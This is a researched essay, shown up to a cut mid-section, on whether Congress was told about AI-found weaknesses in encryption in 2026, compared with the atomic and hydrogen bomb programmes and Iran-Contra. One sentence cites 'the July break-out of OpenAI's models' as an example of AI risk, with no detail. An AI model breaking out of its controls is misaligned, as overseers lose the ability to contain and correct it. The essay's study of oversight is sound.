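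The administration asked the companies to pause. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had stopped AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). Anthropic had been on hold since October, according to one source, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei, writing a day before the Reuters story, was not sure that every company had complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

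The secret was kept for months, then came out within a week. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks that were already impractical. At about the same time, The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on possible breakthroughs. On 2 December, the NSA advised all operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

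The public had trouble judging how serious this was. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's own notice, which referred to a "significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a weakness that is harmless now can still be grave over several years. A briefed legislator could have asked the NSA which of the two statements reflected its view.

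On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the post-quantum standards were unaffected and there was no immediate threat to the public, but both companies moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Although they did not mention a pause, they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

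### A "secret regulatory regime"

VandeHei's article also makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it is unclear why officials hide it. The claim depends on one journalist's unnamed sources, and Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeated it without being able to verify it. VandeHei did not name the models, so some of them may be the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted in June.

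If the report is right, the executive was deciding which AI systems people could buy, under an order that described the arrangement as voluntary. That would largely answer the pointed question in the senators' letter. In August, five senators were asking how the executive made these decisions. Regulation normally comes with a statute, published rules and a right of appeal. Even if every decision was sensible, Congress would be delegating power without knowing how officials used it.

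The arrangement may soon become more formal. The Reuters sources said that the NSA was considering three rules:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.

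The agency had shared the proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would be binding, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

The rule on a first look matters most here, because the NSA both protects codes and breaks them. When it learns of a new weakness, it can work to have the weakness repaired or use it to read foreign messages. If the NSA sees every finding first, it can make that choice before anyone else knows there is one. In 2026 it seems to have chosen defence, since it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected. Nothing guarantees that it will do so again, and Congress created the intelligence committees to watch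 this kind of decision.

### Reasons for keeping the findings secret

The administration and the companies had good reasons to hide the details. If Anthropic had published its method in the summer, attackers could have started using it while almost every bank and ministry still relied on the vulnerable mathematics. Replacing encryption takes years, and some of it is built into equipment that owners cannot easily update. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read when they can, so even a method that won't work for several years threatens secrets sent today.

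Withholding the dates of discovery, as the companies did, also makes sense. A rival who knows a model's size and how many weeks it took to find a weakness can roughly estimate the effort needed to make the same discovery. Even learning only that a weakness exists is useful, because other laboratories then know that the search is worth their time. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the companies are exposed to foreign hackers.

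Officials also had to consider the risk of panic. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the 2 December announcement. VandeHei, who first made the comparison with a secret regime, still called the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that encryption was a special case because the government had a strong interest in it, and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

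Not everybody agreed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would carry out whatever research Americans could not, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some people estimate China's models to be only 90 days behind America's. If that estimate is about right, the United States could lose much of the lead a long pause was meant to protect. Some cryptographers from other countries also risked having the government classify their own work and forbid them to see it.

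These arguments concern whether to do the research and publish it more than whether to tell Congress. A senator can be told that AI companies have found weaknesses in common encryption, and that the NSA has asked them to stop looking for more, without seeing the mathematics. But those two facts were much of the secret. A legislator who let them slip in September would have tipped off other laboratories and alarmed the markets months before the government was ready to give advice. That is a fair reason to tell only a few legislators and to keep all documents in the room. Altman's argument that "the government" should decide who sees what is a weaker reason for secrecy here, because the government includes Congress.

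Speed can't explain silence either. The talks began in the summer and the warning came in December.

### Whether the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight knew

As of 7 December, the public record does not appear to show whether or when anyone told the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight about the encryption findings. The companies wrote only that they had reported to "the US government". VandeHei names the NSA, CAISI and the Trump administration, but does not mention Congress.

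| Who | What is public about their knowledge of the encryption findings |
|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | The companies told them in private talks that began in the summer |
| The administration more widely | It asked the companies to pause |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The NSA briefed it; its technical chief confirmed the discovery in early December |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Its chief executive wrote in early December, "we were briefed on something" |
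| House and Senate intelligence committees | Nothing either way |
| Gang of Eight | Nothing either way |
| The public | A general warning on 2 December, without algorithms or methods |

Public silence is weak evidence that Congress was not briefed, because the agencies rarely announce classified briefings and attendees are not supposed to mention them. Rudd or Clayton may have told eight leaders in August, or both full committees in November. Or legislators may have learned of the findings from the press. The letter of 3 August does not settle the matter, because the senators were asking about a different subject and the talks may barely have started when they wrote it.

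The record shows that knowledge of the discovery extended well beyond the executive branch. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed the British agency, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, then told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. Someone also briefed Cloudflare. Both organizations had an obvious need to know, because they defend large networks, and both may have learned only days before the warning. But since a foreign agency and a private company already knew that the secret existed, it is hard to argue that telling the eight most senior people in Congress would have made the group that knew dangerously large.

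The agencies' legal duty to inform the committees does not cover a company's discovery. The committees have a better claim to hear about the NSA's own acts, including its request for a pause, its reviews of unreleased models and its briefing of the British. A lawyer for the agency could answer that protecting codes is security work, not intelligence. That answer would fail if the NSA had begun using the weaknesses to read foreign communications, but there is no public evidence that it did.

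Knowing earlier could have helped legislators. Congress has to appropriate the money to replace the encryption in government systems, and the fiscal year began on 1 October, after the talks had started. An informed committee might have asked for a larger budget, questioned whether a pause of several months was wise, or asked how well the companies were guarding the findings. This is a guess, and members might have done none of these things, but they would have had the chance before the NSA's advice was final.

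The case provides little evidence about whether legislators leak. The press accounts of the pause rely on unnamed people "familiar with the matter". Those people worked at the companies or in the executive branch if Congress knew nothing, but if a few members did know, outsiders can't rule them out as sources. The Reuters sources had seen or heard of rules that the NSA had sent to companies, so the leak more likely came from the industry or the agency than from Congress.

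### Findings about capability and estimates of research speed

Almost everything the companies are known to have told the agencies concerns what models can do, for example that Mythos can find security flaws and that unreleased models can find weaknesses in cryptography. The research speed-up factor describes the company rather than the model.

Writing about the encryption findings, VandeHei says the companies were making "way faster-than-expected progress" on the mathematics. That could be a sign of AI acceleration, since a company whose research is speeding up will produce surprising models more often. It could equally mean that forecasters had underestimated how good ordinary models would be at this kind of mathematics. A legislator who heard only about the encryption findings could not tell whether AI research was moving at its usual pace or two or three times faster.

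Agencies that test models before release can measure how well a model writes research code or designs an experiment, but to estimate the speed-up they would also need internal company records like those METR examined at Anthropic. There is no public sign that the NSA, CAISI, any other agency or any congressional committee has received such records, or the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published report. Members of Congress can read METR's estimate, which is public.

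Unlike the House of Commons committee that wrote to Anthropic, American legislators don't seem to have asked how much AI is speeding up AI research. The April briefings dealt with hacking and the copying of American models. None of the senators' nine questions concerns the speed-up, although the senators cite the July break-out of OpenAI's models as an example of the risks. METR's estimate came out only later in the year, so the subject may have looked speculative in August.

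The agencies may therefore know no more about AI acceleration than the public does. If so, requiring them to tell Congress what they hear would add nothing until someone required the companies to report. But the companies may have discussed their research speed in the same private talks as encryption without anyone telling a journalist. The encryption findings stayed secret for months, so the lack of press reports about research speed doesn't show that the agencies know nothing about it.

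### The change of control in January 2027

The Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress from the Republicans in January 2027. The Gang of Eight will change less than the rest of Congress because its seats go to the leaders of both parties. Unless the parties replace those leaders, most of them will stay in the group under new titles, with whatever they have already learned.

The committees will change more, because the majority party chooses their chairs, sets their agendas and normally decides whether to issue a subpoena. The five senators who could only request an answer in August will be in the majority party, which can demand one from the administration or directly from the companies. The intelligence committees could also use their annual authorisation bill to require regular reports on research speed.

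Divided government will strengthen both sides' arguments, because a Democratic Congress has more reason to question how a Republican administration reviews AI models, and the administration is more likely to suspect that Democrats will use a briefing to attack it. If officials have so far told the committees little, they will probably face more pressure to brief them in 2027 but be less willing to do so.

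## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1942 to 1954: Congress kept out, then told

The public record for 2026 doesn't show what the leaders of Congress knew about the encryption findings, but the record for the first nuclear weapons mostly does show what they knew, because the government has since released many of the files. During the Second World War, the US army built the atomic bomb with money that nearly every member of Congress voted for without knowing what it was for. A year after the war, Congress gave one of its committees a legal right to know about atomic weapons, and that committee had access to secret information about the far more powerful hydrogen bomb as it was developed. The two periods involve the same kind of secret and some of the same people, but the comparison is imperfect because by 1949 the war was over and the main rival was the Soviet Union instead of Germany.

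### How the army paid for the atomic bomb

The army took charge of atomic research in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project, soon under General Leslie Groves. Groves's rule was that people should know only what their own jobs required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the rule covered soldiers, officials and members of Congress, and nobody got access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

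Keeping Congress out was easy while the project was small. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, recommended in *Present Status and Future Program* (1942) that the president seek at least $315 million from Congress. The War Department paid for the work from two broad headings in its budget, one for army engineering and one for "Expediting Production". Groves later said that plans changed too quickly for a regular budget anyway. But for the fiscal year that began in July 1944 the project needed at least $600 million, and the department had to ask for new money, which it hid inside other requests. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes Groves's figure of $2.19 billion for total spending by the end of 1946.

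The concealment took less trickery than this suggests. Peacefare (2024), a foreign policy blog, points out that wartime spending bills granted lump sums with very few separate items, so only a few members of Congress knew the details of most military spending. Some members seem to have been content not to know. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and asked it not to enquire what the money was for. In his account, which he may have embellished, the members replied by asking whether a billion would be enough.

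### How the War Department turned Truman away

The trouble came from members of Congress whose job was to look for waste. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that investigated war production. The committee decided to visit the project's site near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building the Hanford plutonium works. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, recalled in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the War Department had refused. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, then persuaded Truman to leave the matter until after the war.

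The press learned of the committee's interest anyway. Late in 1943 a columnist in the *Washington Post* wrote that the Truman Committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" project in Washington state. A Spokane newspaper carried the item the same day, and the wire services picked it up. The Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary wartime system of press restraint, had the story withdrawn before it spread far.

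The official history doesn't name the columnist's source, so it would be unfair to blame the committee for the leak. At about the same time, several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's military draft, a brigadier general, on secret work there on a weapon that might end the war. His remark came from the executive side and revealed more than the column did. Still, the Truman episode suggests that telling legislators nothing carries a risk. An investigator who doesn't know why a site is secret has good reason to draw attention to it, and speaking privately with Truman at the start might have prevented the affair.

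Nobody briefed Truman on the bomb while he was vice president. Stimson told him about it only after Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Truman became president.

### What seven leaders agreed to in 1944

By early 1944 the project was too expensive to continue without help from Congress. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February the three men went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, where the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, joined them. Stimson went through the project's history, its cost so far and its probable total cost. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon was likely to be, and Marshall described how it might help win the war.

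In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, with the department's budget officer in place of Marshall. The senators were Alben Barkley and Wallace White, who led the two parties in the Senate, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior members from each party on the subcommittee that handled the army's funding. Stimson recalled that all four promised to "keep absolute silence about it".

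The House leaders also promised to handle the appropriation. According to Groves, the department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the spending bill it had put the requests, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that nobody should question these items, which they had discussed with Stimson and Marshall. Everyone else in Congress would hear only the most general reasons for the spending.

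So seven of the 531 members of Congress knew what the project was for. They came from both parties and, unlike today's Gang of Eight, included members who worked directly on the army's budget. They learned of it before the vote on the new money, but long after the army had decided to build the bomb, when construction was well under way. They could in principle have refused, but they approved the money at once and then kept their colleagues from asking questions, which was why the department had briefed them.

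### Albert Engel and the visit to Oak Ridge

The arrangement held for about a year. In February 1945, Patterson reported that the project employed some 120,000 people. He said members were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing, and were increasingly impatient because they could learn nothing officially. That month he told a House subcommittee in closed session that the department had spent $1.2 billion on its most secret project. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

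Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the Appropriations Committee, wanted information about the project before he approved more money. The department had already talked him out of one trip to the Tennessee plant. On 24 February, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson called the project the department's most important and said he didn't know its nature himself. He also told Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate a letter about the project to a stenographer. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out what public money was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

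The department had three days until Wednesday, when the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report. An objection from Engel during the debate would have publicised the project. Patterson recommended showing him rough costs for land, housing, roads and industrial plant, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel to drop his objections in return for a promise that he could see some of the project's outlying installations.

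Groves and Stimson went to Tennessee on 10 April to prepare, in Stimson's words, "for future trouble with Congressmen". In May five members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at the Clinton Engineer Works, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Clarence Cannon, the committee's chairman, went with George Mahon, Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. They came home ready to support the next budget, convinced that the money had been well spent. A group of senators could not tour Hanford until Japan had surrendered.

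Engel's persistence shows what a single legislator who suspects something can get by using his vote and his right to speak on the floor. His power was crude because it worked by endangering the secret. It got him figures on roads and housing and a guided tour, but no say over the weapon, which the United States used three months later.

### The spies inside the project

The army's history of the project recorded more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorized people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators worried about several Protestant ministers in the South who were preaching about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235. They traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

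About 100 cases involved suspected espionage, and the serious ones were linked to the Soviet Union, then an American ally. From 1942, staff at the Berkeley radiation laboratory passed information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco through members of the Communist Party. By early 1944 a Soviet agent had found sources in the Chicago laboratory too. Security officers discovered and broke up these rings during the war.

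They missed the spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, learned a substantial part of the bomb's technology there and passed it to the Soviets. David Greenglass, an army sergeant, helped his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius obtain secrets from the laboratory, according to the official account of their trial. Theodore Hall, a physicist recruited at eighteen, also gave Soviet agents information about the bomb. The public learned about Hall only in the 1990s, when the US government released decoded Soviet messages. By the summer of 1945, Soviet intelligence almost certainly knew more about the bomb's design than any member of Congress did.

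Groves knowingly took security risks on scientists the project needed. He cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos despite past Communist associations because, as he wrote later, "Speed of accomplishment was paramount". Legislators could contribute only money, and telling seven of them was enough to get it, so the army saw little reason to accept even a small risk by telling more.

Keeping Congress out did not stop the people who leaked the secret. But if all 531 members had known in 1943, somebody would very likely have talked, and Germany might have heard. Groves's restrictions also slowed the project. The physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that they had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because scientists in separate compartments had failed to "put two and two together". James Franck, another physicist, also regretted the lost time but admitted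 that the army had been right to be strict.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of the bomb from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. No party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats.

The AEC had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, the same duty that intelligence agencies now have to the intelligence committees. The committee could call witnesses, issue subpoenas and hire its own staff and experts. Both chambers sent it their atomic energy bills, so the legislators who knew the secrets also wrote the law. A new act in 1954 required the Department of Defense to keep the committee informed in the same way. Hardly any other committee has had such a strong position in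 dealing with a secret programme.

Some members questioned secrecy even though they had access. In a Detroit speech in January 1949, Senator Brien McMahon, the Connecticut Democrat who had sponsored the 1946 act, suggested that the government consider publishing the number of atomic bombs it had. He was uneasy about voting for larger military budgets that he would one day have to account for.

The AEC was also weaker than its control of the bombs implied. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) describes it as having few natural allies and depending on the president's support. The committee sometimes behaved like a small intelligence agency, investigating rumours about the AEC and using what it found for political advantage. During the war, officials had decided what a handful of legislators could hear, but by 1949 officials had reason to be nervous of the legislators.

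### Edwin Johnson reveals the "superbomb"

In September 1949 the United States detected fallout from the first Soviet atomic test. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, wanted to respond with an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The public knew nothing of the argument that followed. In late October the AEC's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, rejected the idea. They said that nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb, that the effort would take resources from ordinary atomic weapons, and that a weapon of that size could become an instrument of genocide.

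The debate over the hydrogen bomb became public through a senator who was trying to defend secrecy. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) reconstructs the television broadcast from a transcript, because no recording survives. On the evening of 1 November, Edwin Johnson, a Colorado Democrat on the Joint Committee, appeared on *Court of Current Issues*, a debate programme staged as a trial, to discuss whether there was too much secrecy in the atomic programme. Johnson thought not, and complained that scientists had a passion for telling everything they knew.

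A science journalist asked why the government didn't release information about nuclear reactors that the Soviets already had. Johnson replied that he was glad of the question, because "there's the thing that is top secret". He said that American scientists had been trying to make a superbomb since Hiroshima and wanted one with "a thousand times the effect" of the Nagasaki bomb, and that this was the big secret the scientists were so anxious to give away.

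Johnson revealed other secrets in the same answer. He claimed that the United States already had a bomb six times as effective as the one dropped on Nagasaki, which exaggerated recent test results that he had no permission to discuss. He also said that American scientists were certain the Soviet bomb used plutonium. That remark may have been more useful to a foreign intelligence service, since it suggested that the Americans had analysed radioactive debris rather than only detecting the shock.

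Hardly anyone noticed for more than two weeks, until the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November. Johnson told the paper that everything he had said came from public sources and "simple logic", a claim Wellerstein calls clearly false. A *Post* editorial advised the senator to "preach what he practices". *Time* reported that gossip about a hydrogen bomb was spreading through Washington.

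The Joint Committee's defenders have to accept that this leak came from a legislator, but it looks like a blunder. Wellerstein considers whether Johnson meant to start a public debate and finds the transcript too rambling for that. It is harder to say how much the leak helped Moscow. Teller believed that Fuchs had attended a 1946 conference on the Super, and Fuchs had certainly worked on a hydrogen bomb design that year, so the Soviets could have known that Americans were interested. Johnson confirmed to them that the interest had continued and revealed it to the American public.

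### What the leak did to Truman's decision

David Lilienthal, who chaired the AEC and opposed the new weapon, saw Truman on the day of the *Post* story and found him "mad as hops". Truman cursed Johnson and the committee, and demanded that the committee stop leaking. More details came out anyway. Truman had let Stimson put him off when he pressed for information about the atomic bomb as a senator, but he couldn't put off this committee as president.

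Truman asked the National Security Council for advice, and it favoured going ahead. When Lilienthal argued against this in January 1950, Truman replied that "we could have had all this re-examination quietly" without Johnson's remark. He said there had since been so much talk in Congress and elsewhere, and people were so excited, that he had no real alternative. On 31 January he announced that the AEC would continue work on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb.

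Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably pushed Truman into making the decision when he did. The evidence that it changed the decision is weaker. It comes from Lilienthal's diary account of what Truman told him, and Truman may have been softening his rejection of Lilienthal's advice. The president's other advisers wanted the bomb, the Soviets had just ended the American monopoly, and most of Congress would have supported the weapon whenever it learned of it. Truman said publicly that the choice was his alone as commander-in-chief. I suspect a quieter debate would have lasted longer and led to the same decision, but what Truman told Lilienthal is a reason for doubt.

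The leak also led to more secrecy. Along with the public announcement, Truman sent the AEC a secret order to release no further official information about the hydrogen bomb without his approval. After ten weeks of open argument, the government stopped taking part.

### Brien McMahon and William Borden press for the bomb

The Joint Committee pushed the executive to move faster on the hydrogen bomb. *U.S. Scientists Work On a Hydrogen Bomb* (The Oregon Statesman, 1950) reported in early February that the committee was urging "utmost speed". The main resistance had come from inside the executive, from Lilienthal and the AEC's own advisers. People who want legislators informed often assume that legislators will restrain the executive, and this case is a counterexample.

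McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, had chosen William Borden as his chief of staff. Borden cared even more about the subject than McMahon did. He had published a book in 1946 about preparing for a nuclear Pearl Harbor, and had challenged Stalin in a newspaper advertisement to choose "atomic war or atomic peace". Borden saw it as his job to find anyone in the AEC who stood in the way of an abundant supply of weapons, and he particularly distrusted Oppenheimer.

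One can defend this as oversight, since elected legislators knew what the executive was doing, thought it too slow and said so. The Soviet test had given them a reason for urgency, and scientists solved the main design problem in 1951 and exploded a test device in November 1952. But this history gives little reason to hope that briefing Congress will slow a dangerous technology. A committee told that AI was doubling the pace of research at an American company, and that China was close behind, might well ask how to go faster.

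### The hydrogen bomb paper that disappeared on a train

By 1952 the supporters and opponents of the hydrogen bomb were arguing over its history. Teller told senior officials that Los Alamos had known since 1946 that the weapon would work, and that the effort to build it had been inadequate. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had opposed the bomb and then helped to develop it, wrote secret memos to show that the successful design was almost the reverse of the one discussed in 1946. Borden's staff soon heard of the memos and decided to write their own account.

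The staff finished the 91-page *Policy and Progress in the H-Bomb Program* in January 1953. Borden wanted it to look neutral, so it presented documents in chronological order, but its purpose was to show that the AEC, and Oppenheimer in particular, had at best neglected the hydrogen bomb and perhaps sabotaged it. To make the case, the staff put the whole story of the successful design in one place, breaking the rule that had kept such information apart since the war. They boasted in the introduction that, as far as they knew, "no similar document is in existence".

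One of them, John Walker, wanted an expert to check the most technical part. He sent a six-page extract to John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who ran a hydrogen bomb project there and was privately helping the committee. Top secret papers could travel only with an armed guard, but the extract was marked secret, a lower classification, so it could go by registered mail. Yet Wheeler later summarised its contents in five points that amounted to the main ideas of the weapon, including the use of radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel.

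On the night of 6 January, Wheeler took the extract on a sleeper train to Washington and read it in his berth. In the morning he left a large envelope in the washroom. While another passenger was inside, he climbed up to watch it over the toilet door, and he then recovered it. When he later opened his suitcase, the smaller envelope with the six pages was gone. He searched the carriage with the porter, tried the station's lost-property office, and then went to tell Borden.

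Borden called the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) around noon and made clear that he would not tell the AEC himself. Agents took the carriage apart and interviewed everyone they could trace. They thought Wheeler had most likely failed to put the pages back after reading them and a cleaner had thrown them away. They found no sign of a spy but couldn't rule one out. Wellerstein adds that Soviet intelligence services have since boasted of their atomic successes but have never claimed to have taken the pages.

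The committee's members were almost as surprised as the AEC. McMahon, who had since died, had apparently approved the history, and his successor, Carl Durham, had allowed the work to continue. The other sixteen members don't seem to have known it existed. Senator William Knowland found out when President Dwight Eisenhower took him aside at a social event and berated him about the loss. At an emergency session in February, the committee dismissed Borden. The AEC reprimanded Wheeler but kept him because it needed him.

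Borden came to suspect that Oppenheimer had arranged the loss. In November 1953 he wrote to the FBI's director that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The letter contained no new evidence, but Strauss, now chairman of the AEC, used it to start the proceedings that stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance in 1954. The Department of Energy has since reversed that decision, as Physics Today's *PT archives revisited* (2023) notes.

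Congress was not solely to blame, because the physicist who mislaid the pages worked on the executive's bomb programme. But the pages would not have existed without the committee's staff. This complicates the case for letting cleared staff attend secret briefings, which Pozen favours. Staff gave the Joint Committee the technical knowledge to challenge the AEC, knowledge the seven leaders of 1944 never had, but they also used it in a private campaign that most of the committee's members knew nothing about.

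### What the legislature's knowledge changed

Whether Congress authorised the atomic bomb depends on what counts as consent. The writer Garry Wills has objected that presidents spent some $2 billion without explicit authorisation (*Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills' 'Bomb Power'*). Pry answers that the project would have been impossible without the help of Congress. Both are right about the facts. Congress provided the money through lawful votes, but the members who cast nearly all of them didn't know what it was for. When members found out in August 1945, they turned to building a permanent atomic programme, which suggests that most would have agreed. But by then the bomb had worked and the war was ending. Engel's questions would have looked much wiser if the army had spent $2 billion on a failure.

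The Joint Committee's consent was worth more, because eighteen people with legal powers could follow the programme over several years. But it was still narrow, because until Johnson's blunder the rest of Congress had no more chance to discuss the hydrogen bomb than it had had with the atomic bomb.

The first period looks better on leaks. None of the seven leaders is known to have talked, while a member of the Joint Committee revealed a major secret on television within about three years of the committee's creation. But the seven had to keep quiet for eighteen months at most, and they had help from the Office of Censorship, which in 1943 could get an item about Hanford withdrawn. No such office existed in 1949, so Truman could do nothing about the television disclosure. A president who briefed congressional leaders about AI today would have no such office either.

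No spy is known to have obtained nuclear secrets through a member of Congress or a committee employee in either period. The proven losses came from laboratories and from a scientific team that an ally had sent. This record is stronger evidence for the years after 1946, when the committee and its staff held a great deal that Moscow wanted, than for 1944, when only seven legislators knew anything and spies may have had little reason to approach them.

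The wartime example may also be hard to repeat. Bush wrote in 1949 that Congress had put billions into the bomb because its leaders trusted Stimson and had the confidence of their colleagues. Stimson was a Republican serving a Democratic president in a war that both parties supported. Pry suggests that American politics is now so much more partisan that such trust might be impossible, even if the threat were equally grave.

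## The Iran arms sales, 1985 to 1986: notice withheld from everyone in Congress

The War Department told seven legislators about the atomic bomb because it needed Congress to fund the project. Ronald Reagan's administration needed no vote to secretly sell missiles to Iran in 1985 and 1986, and it told nobody in Congress. The law already let a president limit notice of such a secret to eight congressional leaders, but Reagan did not tell even them. The affair therefore shows how executive-only disclosure worked when the president could have informed a few legislators instead.

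### Missiles for hostages, and money for the Contras

Starting in 1984, militants in Lebanon with ties to Iran kidnapped several Americans, including William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut. The United States publicly refused to bargain with terrorists and was urging other countries not to arm Iran, which was at war with Iraq. In July 1985, Reagan nevertheless approved in principle a plan to sell Iran American antitank missiles through Israel, hoping Iran would get the hostages released.

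The *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (U.S. Congress, 1988) shows that the first sales achieved little. Israel sent 96 missiles in August and 408 in September, and the kidnappers released one hostage, the clergyman Benjamin Weir. In November the CIA arranged a delivery of 18 antiaircraft missiles, which Iran rejected within days.

Oliver North, a marine officer on the White House National Security Council staff, used part of the proceeds from later sales to supply the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The Contras came partly from the remnants of the old Nicaraguan military, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Since October 1984, Congress had barred agencies involved in intelligence from spending money on them.

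### The finding of January 1986

On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a finding that authorised the sales to Iran and directed William Casey, the CIA's director, not to report it to Congress until Reagan said otherwise. Before then, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran-Contra Affair*, Reagan had approved the first sales only orally, and the CIA's general counsel had issued a retroactive finding for a later shipment. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, admitted destroying the retroactive finding. Reagan admitted signing the January finding but later claimed he had never read it.

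Reagan did not order anyone to tell Congress that winter, spring or summer. In May his former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, flew secretly to Tehran for talks. By November almost ten months had passed since the finding, and more than a year since the first missile shipment. Congress had still not been told, although Israeli officials, an Iranian middleman, a Saudi arms dealer and two sets of Iranian contacts all knew about the sales.

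Legislators who asked about North's work for the Contras got false answers. In September 1985 Lee Hamilton, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee and therefore a member of the Gang of Eight, questioned McFarlane behind a soundproof door. McFarlane denied that North had given the Contras military advice or handled their money. Hamilton said he was willing to take McFarlane's word, and the committee dropped the matter. Poindexter later testified that he had deliberately withheld information about the supply operation when the same committee asked for a briefing on North, the MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported.

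### The story in *Ash-Shiraa*

The Lebanese magazine *Ash-Shiraa* revealed the talks and McFarlane's trip on 3 November 1986, and the *New York Times* reported the story the next day. According to Byrne (2014), in *Who Leaked Ronald Reagan's 1985-1986 Arms-for-Hostages Deals*, most observers blame the leak on supporters of Mehdi Hashemi, a radical whom the Iranian authorities had arrested that autumn. Hashemi's supporters had already spread leaflets about the deals around Tehran, and two Iranians visited the magazine's editor four days before it went to press. A 1989 article in a CIA journal blamed Syria instead, but Byrne points out that it relied almost entirely on what seems to have been one informant.

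Neither theory involves Congress, which had not been told about the sales, so the case can't show whether eight congressional leaders would have kept the secret. Excluding them did not protect it, because the people most likely to talk were Iranians who had to be involved in the operation.

After the story broke, Poindexter still argued for silence because Iran might get more hostages released. Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, wanted to tell Congress and the public everything. Reagan sided with Poindexter at first. While officials prepared to testify to the intelligence committees, North and McFarlane wrote false accounts of the 1985 shipments. The attorney general, Edwin Meese, found out about the Contra money during a weekend inquiry and announced it on 25 November.

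### What "timely" meant to the Justice Department

The law required Reagan to give the intelligence committees "timely" notice but set no deadline. Kurtz (1986) reported in *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway* that the law also carried no penalty.

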